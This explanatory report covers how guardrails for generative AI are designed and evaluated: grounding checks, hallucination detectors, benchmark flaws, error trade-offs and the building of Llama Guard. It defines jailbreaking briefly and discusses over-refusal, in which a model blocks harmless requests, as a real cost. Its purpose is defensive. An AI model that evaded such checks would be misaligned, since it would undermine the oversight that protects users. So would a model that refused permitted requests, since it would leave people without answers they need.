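# Guardrails for generative AI: how they are designed and how well they work

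## What guardrails are and the four risks they address

A guardrail is a check on what goes into or comes out of a generative AI model. It can block, change, escalate or record what it inspects. Generative AI models produce text, images or other content from patterns in their training data. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, do this by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Their answers are fluent and many are correct, but their false statements and dangerous suggestions are just as fluent. Companies that offer a model to customers therefore add software to check it, from simple lists of banned phrases to guard models, which are separate AI models that label each request or answer as allowed or not allowed.

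*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input, its output or both, and determines if and how to act to reduce the risk in them. If a request relates to child exploitation, for example, the guardrail may stop it from reaching the model or adapt the answer so that it becomes harmless. Deciding whether to act is separate from deciding how, so a guardrail may correctly detect that a user is in distress but respond badly by sending a bare refusal. Among the open-source tools the paper reviews, Meta's Llama Guard is a guard model that sorts requests and answers into categories chosen by its operator and leaves other software to act on the result. Guardrails AI can also act on an error it finds in an answer by generating a corrective prompt, having the model answer again and checking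 the new answer.

### Guardrails, training and company policy

Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Any tendency to refuse that the model learns in training is part of the same network that writes its answers. A guardrail works from outside on a finished model, so a company can add one even if it cannot see or alter the model's internals. Company policy consists of rules for people about who may launch a chatbot, who is responsible for its mistakes, and what customers may use it for. Policy does not block messages by itself, but it supplies the rules that a guardrail enforces.

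Many writers use "guardrail" broadly. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) defines guardrails as "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries", and its examples include leaving harmful data out of training, filtering a running model's output, and procedures for human oversight. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) defines them as "mechanisms, policies, or constraints". In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) say a guardrail can be trained into a model or placed around it. Other authors define the term more narrowly. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) separates training methods from guardrail systems, which it places at the boundary between model and user. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the word only for mechanisms that verify an AI's outputs before they can affect the real world. In *Safeguarding Large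 Language Models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) use "safeguard" and "guardrail" interchangeably.

The narrow sense of "guardrail" is more useful to anyone who has to build or evaluate one. A guardrail in this sense makes a separate decision about each message, so its owner can count the errors and adjust the guardrail without changing the model. "Safeguard" can then keep its wider meaning of any measure that reduces risk, including training and company procedures.

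### Four failures at a health insurer

A hypothetical health insurer has a chatbot on its website that answers members' questions. The chatbot runs on a language model that the insurer rents from a developer, and it can look up the insurer's plan documents. In one week, the chatbot fails four times.

A health plan's chatbot tells a member that the plan covers 30 physiotherapy visits a year without a referral, but the plan document sets a limit of 12 and requires a referral. Another member writes that they no longer want to live, and the chatbot replies with a link to the claims form. A third user pastes in a doctor's note and asks the chatbot to change the date of an injury so that the treatment falls within the period of cover, and the chatbot does so. When the first member complains about the physiotherapy bill, the staff cannot establish which plan document the chatbot used, because the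 system kept no record.

The physiotherapy answer is a **hallucination**, a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in the source supplied to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this confabulation. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) applies the term to false content presented with confidence, output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the model produced earlier in the same context. It describes confabulation as a natural result of how generative models work, since a model that reproduces the statistics of its training data will sometimes produce a likely sentence that is untrue. In one of its examples, a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

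Whether an answer is true and whether the documents support it are separate questions. If the insurer's chatbot correctly quotes last year's plan document, its answer has a source but is still false, so a check that compares answers with documents depends on somebody keeping the documents current. If the chatbot states a true rule that appears in none of the documents, the insurer still has reason to stop the answer, because nobody can confirm it from the material at hand.

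**Harmful output** is content that can hurt the person who reads it or others, whatever the user intended. NIST includes threats, incitement, hateful material and recommendations of self-harm in a similar category. It also cites studies in which people disclosed mental health problems to chatbots and reacted badly to unhelpful replies when distressed. The link to the claims form is that kind of failure. A filter that read only the answer would pass it, because it contains no offensive words and is harmful only as a reply to that message.

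**Misuse** is the deliberate use of a model to do harm or break rules. The altered doctor's note reads like any other, so a check on the answer alone would again find nothing. The evidence is in the request, but with a more careful forger it might exist only in facts that never reach the chatbot, such as the true date of the injury. Misuse often involves jailbreaking, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define as submitting prompts designed to bypass safeguards and make a system produce harmful content. The forger at the insurer, however, asked for the note without trying to bypass any safeguard. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a study of public perceptions, lists malicious use and a model's weakness against adversarial prompts as separate types of failure. It also lists guardrails that fail, or that create a new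 problem in the attempt to prevent one.

**Lack of traceability** means that nobody can establish which sources, model version and steps produced an output, or whether an AI produced it at all. Unlike the other three risks, it harms nobody at the time the chatbot answers. The harm comes later, when the insurer cannot tell whether a fault lay in an old document, the search that fetched it or the model, and so cannot fix it with confidence. NIST describes this difficulty for generative AI in general, noting that the owner of a system built from many outside components and data sources has little means of tracing a fault to any one of them.

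One bad answer can belong to several categories. The physiotherapy answer starts as a hallucination and becomes a financial harm once the member books the visits. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, lists misinformation, legal exposure, medical risk and financial harm among the consequences of hallucinated output. It also lists traceable evidence sources among the remedies, which links hallucination to traceability. The same false sentence about a vaccine may be a prediction error in one conversation and commissioned propaganda in another. When designing a check, it helps to ask what the check would have to examine. The physiotherapy case requires the answer and the plan document, the suicidal member's case requires the conversation, and the forged note requires the request. Inspecting messages could not have supplied the missing record, because the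 system had to write it at the time.

### What the four categories leave out

NIST published AI 600-1 in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk, and both are voluntary. AI 600-1 names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and it covers only risks for which there was evidence at the time. These twelve risks only partly overlap with the four categories. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists the general framework as under revision, and NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment in December 2026.

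| Risk in NIST AI 600-1 | Nearest of the four categories |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities | Misuse |
| Confabulation | Hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Harmful output; misuse where the user seeks it |
| Data privacy | None |
| Environmental impacts | None |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Harmful output for hateful stereotypes; otherwise none |
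| Human-AI configuration (over-reliance, emotional entanglement) | None |
| Information integrity | Hallucination, misuse and traceability |
| Information security | Misuse, in part |
| Intellectual property | None |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Harmful output; misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Traceability |

For an insurer, privacy is the most serious omission from the four headings. Suppose the chatbot tells one member about another member's diagnosis. The statement is true and has a source, its wording is inoffensive, the person who asked meant no harm, and the system logged every step, so this grave failure passes under all four headings. Guardrails can help prevent such disclosures. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of a guardrail that masks personal details in a customer record before the model summarises it.

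Bias is harder for guardrails to catch. NIST notes that a language model may perform worse in languages other than English or in certain dialects. If the insurer's chatbot gives less detailed answers in Spanish than in English, each Spanish answer may still be accurate and polite, so a check that reads one message at a time has nothing to flag. Finding the problem requires comparing many answers across groups of users. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), research on toxicity filtering and bias removal shows that guardrails can also introduce failures of their own when their designers define safety by a narrow proxy.

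Of the remaining gaps, copyright concerns the content of outputs, so a check could search an answer for copied passages. No check on messages can address the energy a model consumes. Over-reliance depends mostly on the user, but it makes hallucination more harmful, because a member who trusts the chatbot completely will not open the plan document to check its answers.

Other lists also leave out risks. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. They narrowed the scope of their 2026 edition to exclude bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered. The available tools also varied in coverage. When Dong and colleagues surveyed six guardrail tools and related software packages in 2024, they credited all six with some ability to deal with hallucination and toxic content, three with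 fairness, and only one, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, with privacy. An insurer that chose its checks from the four categories alone could easily leave its members' records unprotected.

### From a risk to an action

Software can't guard against a risk until someone turns it into specific requirements. Dong and colleagues say much of the difficulty of building guardrails is in establishing these requirements, which vary with national law and with the setting, and they call for people from several disciplines to settle them. The physiotherapy answer shows what this involves.

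The risk is that a member relies on a benefit that does not exist and receives a bill. A good rule to prevent this would be: "A passage in the member's current plan document must support every statement about what the plan covers, what limits apply and what the member pays." "The chatbot must not hallucinate" would be a poor rule because it gives a checker nothing to compare the answer with. The better rule specifies the source, requires the current version, and does not apply to greetings or general health information. It does not settle whether "physiotherapy is usually covered" counts as a statement about cover. The insurer's lawyers and claims staff have to decide that, because an engineer would be guessing.

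The check runs after the model writes an answer and before the member sees it. Software picks out the statements about cover, finds the relevant passages in the plan document and gives the answer a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that at least one statement is more likely to lack support, and the guardrail acts when the score exceeds a threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a more cautious scoring method for rules with disputed wording. The guardrail estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of the rule, and rejects the output if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Under that method, "usually covered" would raise the score even if only some of the insurer's lawyers objected to it.

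Then comes the action, and the insurer has four to choose from.

- **Block.** The member receives a short message with a link to the plan document in place of the answer. This is quick and cheap, and it leaves the question unanswered.
- **Rewrite.** The software returns the answer to the model together with the passage about the 12-visit limit, asks for a corrected version and checks that version too. The member waits a little longer, and the second attempt may also be wrong.
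- **Ask a human.** An employee who knows the plans reads the draft and approves or corrects it before it goes out. This suits costly questions, such as cover for surgery, and it works only while the queue is short.
- **Log.** The answer goes out, and the system records the score, the passage, the document version and the verdict for later review.

Existing software offers similar choices. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform for overseeing AI systems whose engine can respond to a rule violation by only logging it, by warning or by blocking. Logging adds little overhead and should accompany every other action, since without it the insurer would repeat its fourth failure each time it corrected its first. The right action depends on the risk. Blocking is tolerable for a question about physiotherapy, but a suicidal member who receives a blocked-message notice has been failed a second time. In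 that case the guardrail should bring in a trained person or at least show a crisis line. Most designs combine several checks so that one may catch what another misses.

### Counting a guardrail's mistakes

Any such check lets some bad answers through and flags some good ones. To find out how often, the insurer needs a set of answers that people have already checked. Suppose its staff compare 1,000 of the chatbot's answers about cover with the plan document by hand, and find that 50 contain an unsupported statement and 950 do not. They then run the guardrail over the same answers at three thresholds. All the counts are hypothetical.

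| Threshold | Bad answers caught | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Good answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48 | 2 | 190 | 760 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 855 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 19 | 931 |

Recall is the share of bad items that the guardrail catches. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 45 out of 50, so recall is 90 percent. The miss rate is the share it fails to catch, here 5 out of 50, or 10 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 95 out of 950, which is also 10 percent. Recall and the false positive rate have different denominators, and a supplier who quotes only one of them leaves out half of the result. For example, a guardrail that flagged every answer would have a recall of 100 percent, but its false positive rate would also be 100 percent.

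A low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms. At the 0.5 threshold, the guardrail flags 140 answers, and 95 of those, about two thirds, are good. Good answers outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so even a small share of the good ones can outnumber nearly all of the bad ones. If the insurer improved its chatbot until only 5 answers in 1,000 were bad, and the guardrail's rates stayed the same, about 100 of every 104 flags would be false alarms. The employees reviewing the flagged answers might well stop reading carefully.

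Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering it can only add flags, because every answer that scores above 0.8 also scores above 0.5. Some of the added flags fall on good answers because the scores of good and bad answers overlap. A clumsy but correct answer may score higher than a smooth invention. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 15 more bad answers and flags 76 more good ones, about five false alarms for each extra catch. Lowering it further to 0.3 catches 3 more bad answers and flags another 95 good ones, about 32 false alarms for each extra catch. Whether the extra catches justify the false alarms depends on the harm a bad answer could do. They probably don't for a misquoted limit on physiotherapy, but they may for a wrong answer about cover for emergency surgery. Reducing both errors at once requires a better score, which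 means a better checker or better documents for it to consult.

The harm from a false positive also depends on what the guardrail does in response. The member never notices if it only logs the event, but if it blocks, the result is over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a harmless request. Over-refusal can also come from training, when a model declines a harmless question with no guardrail involved. For an insurer, over-refusal is not always a safe error, because a member who cannot find out whether the plan covers a scan may put off having it. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) examined several commercial products in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* and found that strengthening security often reduced usability.

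*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that for some rules, no guard can be both sound (blocking every forbidden output) and permissive (passing every permitted one), however well it is engineered. Either property is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or passing everything. For a model that can produce any finite string of text, a guard with both properties exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for any text, whether it breaks the rule. A fixed list of banned phrases is decidable, but idealised rules that depend on whether a statement is true, or on what a piece of code will do when it runs, are not. Under an undecidable rule, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many possible outputs.

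The theorem sets no minimum for the average error in ordinary use, and Amer and colleagues identify cases where exact enforcement remains possible, including outputs of limited length. The insurer's rule concerns short answers and a finite document, so most of its errors will come from an imperfect checker and very few from the limits of computation. When a rule depends on meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and the kind of adversary for which it holds. This advice still applies to the insurer, which cannot keep a promise that the chatbot will never invent a coverage rule. It could instead commit to catching at least 90 percent of unsupported statements in answers to members' ordinary questions while flagging no more than 10 percent of sound answers, the hypothetical figures at the middle threshold. It would need a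 separate figure for people who are trying to fool the check.

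## Checking answers for hallucination

A grounding check compares an answer with documents and acts on any claims they do not support. Grounding usually starts before the model answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, so that the model can answer from them and rely less on memory. The insurer's chatbot uses RAG but still promised 30 physiotherapy visits when the plan allows 12. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that language models frequently add unsupported or contradictory statements even when they have the relevant passages.

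### A grounding check, step by step

Suppose the chatbot had written, "Your plan covers 30 physiotherapy visits a year. You don't need a referral, and you pay $20 a visit." The fee is right, but the other two statements are wrong. The check takes four steps.

1. Retrieve the passages of the plan document that bear on the answer. The software can reuse the passages the chatbot received, which is cheap, or search again using the wording of the answer, which may turn up a passage that the first search missed.
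2. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own. Here there are three: the plan covers 30 physiotherapy visits a year, the member needs no referral for physiotherapy, and the member pays $20 a visit.
3. Test each claim against the passages. A language model acting as judge reads both and decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do not mention it.
4. Delete the unsupported claims, correct them from the passages, or withhold the answer.

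Deleting is the easiest of these actions, but it can mislead the member. If the software removes only the sentence about referrals, the member may still assume that no referral is necessary. Correcting the sentence avoids this. Mistakes in the earlier steps can also make the check fail. The judge never checks a claim that the software fails to extract, and if the search fetches last year's plan, the chatbot may give a false limit and the judge may approve it.

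An early fact-checking guardrail, built at Nvidia and described in *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), gave a model the evidence and the whole answer and asked it for a single yes or no. Newer checks assess each claim separately and read more of the source. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to grade a benchmark. For each claim, it searches the web in up to five rounds, opens full documents, including PDFs, and keeps roughly the 1,500 most relevant words. It then decides whether the cited source exists with the details given, and whether that source contains what the answer attributes to it.

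Fan and colleagues compared their judge with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims from ten answers. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97 percent of decisions about whether the reference was correct and 87.9 percent of decisions about content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 percent of the content decisions, so some of these are hard for people too. Checking the ten answers took the students around ten hours.

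### Why long answers need more checking

A model that rarely gets a claim wrong can still make errors in many of its longer answers. If each claim has a 99 percent chance of being right, and one wrong claim makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that an answer with *n* claims is entirely right is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 82 percent for 20 claims and 61 percent for 50.

Real errors often come in clusters. If the chatbot reads the wrong plan, it may get the limit, the referral rule and the fee all wrong. When errors cluster like this, fewer answers contain one than the formula predicts. Treating errors as independent can still be a fair approximation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on elementary tasks such as counting mugs in a picture. The top five models succeeded on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts and averaged 85.8 percent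 when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four related prompts. If the four successes were independent, those single-attempt rates would give between 85 and 92 percent.

The checker's false alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of correct claims, which would be a rather good rate. About 18 percent of 20-claim answers with no errors would still get at least one flag, and a guardrail that withholds the whole answer after any flag would block all of them. Correcting only the flagged claims would do less damage, as would having the chatbot give shorter answers.

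### Other ways to detect an invention

A grounding check needs a source to compare the answer with. For general questions without one, Rebedea and colleagues built a second guardrail that has the model answer the same question several times, at a setting that makes the answers vary. It then prompts a model to check whether one answer agrees with the rest. The reasoning is that invented details are more likely than accurate ones to change from one answer to the next.

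The test of this guardrail used 20 questions with a false premise. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, could not deflect such questions by itself, and the guardrail intercepted 70 percent of them. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the guardrail raised the share handled properly from 65 to 95 percent. Each question was worth five percentage points, and false premises are only one narrow kind of difficult question, so the result showed that the idea could work but not how well it would do on ordinary questions. The method also takes more computation, since every extra sample is another answer to generate, and it misses any mistake that the model makes consistently, as when the insurer's chatbot finds the old plan every time and all its samples agree.

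Another approach reads the model's activations, the numbers that its network computes as it processes text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on answers already labelled as sound or hallucinated. Running a probe takes little computation. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured about a tenth of a second per prompt for an established probe called SAPLMA, whereas a common sampling method needed ten more passes through the model. The main requirements are labelled examples and access to the model's internals. The hypothetical insurer rents its model, so it lacks that access. A probe may also need retraining for each use, because *PARALLAX* found that probes trained on one dataset often did little better than guessing on another.

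*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors, grouped by the access to the model they require, on 17 datasets. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best scores usually came from detectors that read the model's activations, but so did some of the worst. On one small Llama model, detectors that used only the probabilities of the words in the answer averaged 0.66, the same as those that read activations. Asking the model how confident it was scored 0.58, while three methods that compare several sampled answers scored 0.68 or 0.69.

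Exact matching needs no language model. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a check that searches the source document for each extracted figure. In their worked example, the confidence score has four parts: 0.30 for finding the exact figure, 0.40 for finding it beside the expected label, such as "Total Due", 0.15 for a valid format and 0.15 for a plausible size. The correct total of €1,234.56 scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, the figure scores 0.30, because it has a valid format and a plausible size but does not appear in the document.

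The label matters because a plan document may well contain an unrelated 30, perhaps in a notice period. Matching takes little computation and works well for amounts, dates and policy numbers. It would also work for names on a fixed list. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five recent models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the software packages they mentioned, and a lookup in the official package index would catch a name that does not exist. But "you don't need a referral" contains no figure to look up, and a document can state the opposite rule in many ways.

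### When to decline

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is too low. A scoring rule makes the right cut-off precise. Give a correct answer 1 point, declining 0 points, and a wrong answer a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the chosen confidence level. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

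This is positive only when *p* is greater than the confidence level *t*, so a model scores better on average by declining when *p* is lower. At a level of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3 points and at 0.9 it is 9. With no penalty, *t* is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. Fan and colleagues suspect that this incentive explains a pattern they found in answers to short questions. Models often declined when asked about artworks and papers that did not exist, but guessed about obscure real ones, where a guess had some chance of being right.

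An insurer can apply the rule in reverse, using the harm from a wrong answer to set the penalty. If a wrong answer about surgery does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good (a hypothetical ratio), the penalty is 19 points and the chatbot should answer only when its confidence is above 95 percent. The rule gives declining a score of zero, but declining usually does some harm to a member who needs to know. If declining loses 1 point on the same scale, the cut-off drops to 90 percent.

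All of this assumes that *p* is well calibrated. Stated confidence performed poorly in OpenHalDet, which suggests that asking the model is a poor way to estimate *p*. The insurer would do better to take the scores from its grounding check and count how often answers with each score were right, using answers that staff have already marked.

Some newer models decline to answer far more readily than older ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on questions beyond their knowledge and measured wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. The share was 98 to 99 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, but 3 to 4 percent for its later GPT-5 nano and mini models. But when Fan and colleagues asked GPT-5 nano for long, detailed answers with citations, they judged 85 percent of its output to be hallucinated.

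Refusals also complicate comparisons between models. In the study of invented software packages, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invention per package mentioned but the lowest per response, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

### How often models still hallucinate with sources at hand

Early legal research tools showed that access to sources was not enough to prevent hallucination. Some vendors marketed their AI tools as free of hallucination, but Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading ones in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) and found, according to Răduță and colleagues, that they still fabricated citations and misstated court decisions. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court ordered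 lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

HalluHard, the benchmark that Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, has 950 questions: 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Of the legal questions, 200 came from the Stanford study. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. To limit costs, the researchers scored 100 questions from each of the first three fields and all 200 on programming. They checked up to five claims from each answer, except in programming, where one invented package or function made the whole response count as hallucinated.

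The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2 percent, compared with 60.0 percent without search. Search lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode from 53.8 to 38.2 percent. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus 4.5 on programming.

The results on research questions show which errors search removed. The figures are percentages of claims, and one claim can fail in both ways.

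| Model | Faulty or invented reference | Source does not support the content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

With search, both models usually cited real papers, but they still often cited them for claims the papers did not contain. A check that only confirms a source exists would miss most of these errors. The insurer's chatbot could link to the correct plan document and still misquote the limit, and the link would make the mistake more convincing.

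The 30 percent figure does not apply to everyday use, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. They note that the GPT-5 models got down to around 1 percent on an older test about well-documented topics, without web search. Their judge also disagreed with people on about one content decision in eight. Many of the research failures arose because the models could not open PDFs found by search, a problem that an insurer can avoid by supplying the text itself. Later turns are still a risk for any chatbot. Hallucination rose as conversations went on in the fields that required citations, and 3 to 20 percent of the incorrect references from a first answer appeared again later.

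Newer models have replaced those in the HalluHard results, and some do much better on at least one other test. AA-Omniscience, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and lets the model say that it does not know. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains that the test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, including those where it admitted ignorance. In June 2026 the rate was 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 48 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 28 percent for the open-weight GLM-5.2. By November, Voss reports, Google's then unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 4.2 percent, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly.

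By that definition, a model that got 45 of 100 questions right and had a rate of 4.2 percent would give about 2 wrong answers and decline 53 times. At a rate of 86 percent, it would give about 47 wrong answers. The lower rate is a large improvement, and it comes from declining questions the model would otherwise get wrong. The test does not measure how faithfully the model would report a plan document, so the insurer still has to check that on its own questions.

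### Testing the detectors

Published scores for hallucination detectors can be very high, and two papers from May 2026 give reasons to distrust them. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, use the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are truly bad:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

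At the middle threshold, the hypothetical insurer's guardrail had a recall of 0.90 but a precision of 0.32, which gives an F1 score of 0.47. F1 depends on how common bad answers are. A guardrail that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 0.67 if half the answers were bad, but less than 0.10 if 5 percent were bad, as in the insurer's case.

Chen and colleagues compared detectors on several datasets. HaluEval, an older one, contains hallucinated answers that researchers instructed a model to write. For TRIVIA+, a dataset of 3,224 examples that Chen and colleagues created, three models answered questions from supplied documents, and people labelled the errors that occurred naturally. The table gives F1 scores for three of the detectors.

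| Detector | HaluEval | TRIVIA+ | TRIVIA+, documents over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on labelled examples | 0.996 | 0.663 | 0.504 |
| Language model as judge | 0.825 | 0.694 | 0.621 |
| Comparison of repeated samples | 0.869 | 0.675 | 0.508 |

The trained detector scored an almost perfect 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where it was no better than the others. Wrong answers written deliberately for a test seem to have a recognisable style, which the detector learned, while natural errors look much like correct answers. TRIVIA+ also has a lower share of bad answers, 35 percent against 50 percent, but this explains only a small part of the drop. Nvidia's 2023 fact-checking test had the same weakness. Rebedea and colleagues reported 80 percent accuracy, but a model had produced the wrong answers in the test by rewriting correct ones.

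Every detector did worse on long documents, and 5,000 characters is only two or three pages. An insurance plan is usually much longer, so a check that selects the relevant clauses well has an advantage over one that gives the judge the whole document. The judge in these tests was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model by late 2026, and a current one would probably score higher. Even after training, individual human annotators labelled correctly only about 77 percent of the time, so the researchers collected several votes on each sentence.

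A judge's measured accuracy also depends on where the labels come from. Chen and colleagues found that one version of the judge had an F1 of 0.93 when scored against labels from a language model, but 0.69 when scored against labels that people had verified. A company that labels its test data with a model similar to the one it is testing will overestimate how well its guardrail works.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a different flaw, which mainly affects detectors that read a model's activations. These detectors are meant to pick up signs, during generation, that the model's output is made up. Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined six datasets, and in four of them the prompt already contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer, which doesn't happen in real use. A detector can therefore score well by responding to differences in wording between the two answers, without learning anything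 about the model's uncertainty.

To measure how much the benchmark's construction affects scores, the DRIFT paper compared its detector with a control that sees only the words of the answers and has no access to the model. On HaluEval, the control reached an AUROC of 0.98 and DRIFT reached 0.96. DRIFT's score fell to 0.62 when the model had to write its answers freely, so most of its apparent skill had come from the way the benchmark was built.

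The results on freely written answers are less clear. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both reached 0.91, but the control reached 0.77 on the same data. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from supplied documents and annotated by people, most methods scored close to chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

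Li and colleagues report much better results on RAGTruth. The MIND detector reached 0.84 on one of their models, against 0.51 in PARALLAX. The two studies used different models and different labels. Li and colleagues had each model write new answers and used GPT-4o-mini to label them, so a trained probe may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o-mini's labels. RAGTruth's human labels are for answers written by older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. If PARALLAX passed those answers through a newer model, its detectors used activations from a model that had not written the text, which could hide a real signal. Until this disagreement is resolved, buyers have little reason to trust a high score for this kind of detector without testing it on their own data.

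### "Zero hallucination, by construction"

Răduță and colleagues work for FlowX.AI, which sells AI systems to businesses. They accept that every language model can hallucinate and argue that "zero hallucination" should describe the system built around the model. Their design, HALO, combines retrieval, checks on each answer, refusal when there is too little evidence, a record of sources and continuous monitoring. They write that a hallucination in such a system cannot reach the user "unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected".

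They tested part of the design on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, using a simplified version of the matching check and not the company's product. About 35 percent of the answers were hallucinated. The check caught 84 percent of these, but its precision was 0.415, which implies that it also flagged roughly 64 percent of the sound answers. About 19 percent of the answers that passed still contained a hallucination. The F1 score was 0.556, compared with 0.52 for flagging every answer.

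Răduță and colleagues call the check a strong detector for structured data, where the model turns a record with fixed fields into prose. It scored 0.776 on that task. But their tables together imply that about 64 percent of those answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have scored 0.78. They also imply that the check flagged about 93 percent of the answers, hallucinated or not. The AUROC of 0.667 shows that its scores carry some information, but at the chosen threshold the check was hardly selective. Refusing to answer helped somewhat. When the system withheld the half of all 2,700 answers with the weakest support, the share of delivered answers without hallucinations rose from 65 to 76 percent.

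These results do not test the full design, and the paper concedes that "containment is not elimination" and that some errors will escape. That concession is hard to reconcile with the title. Even in the paper's invented case study, about an insurer that extracts data from claims, the hallucination score is still 0.08 after the system has corrected itself.

The paper also tested ordinary judges, which read each answer against its source. On the same RAGTruth answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an AUROC of 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.843, compared with 0.640 for matching. Averaging the matching score with either judge's score gave a slightly lower AUROC than the judge's alone. For prose like the physiotherapy answer, a second language model was therefore the better check, although it can also be wrong about what a document says.

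## Filtering harmful output

A company that wants to filter harmful output has to write down what counts as harmful and get a model to recognise it, because a harm filter, unlike a grounding check, has no document to compare the answer with. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is old by current standards, but Meta described in detail how it was built.

### How a guard model is built

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) defined six categories of harmful content: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled drugs, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. For each one they wrote a guideline on what is and isn't allowed. To create labelled examples, they took opening requests from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness and had one of Meta's own models write answers, some compliant and some refusing. In-house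 specialists labelled each request and each answer separately. This produced 13,997 pairs. The researchers used about three quarters of them to train a small Llama 2 model and kept the rest as a test set.

The examples included 3,915 requests about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm, of which about 22 were in the test set. With so few, missing one lowers the measured recall for that category by more than four percentage points. An insurer that cares most about self-harm would learn little from a good overall score.

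The trained model reads the categories and the conversation, and its first word is "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it assigns to "unsafe" is the score. To get a score for one category, the software runs the model with only that category in its instructions. The highest category score can then serve as an overall score:

overall score = max(score₁, score₂, …, scoreₙ)

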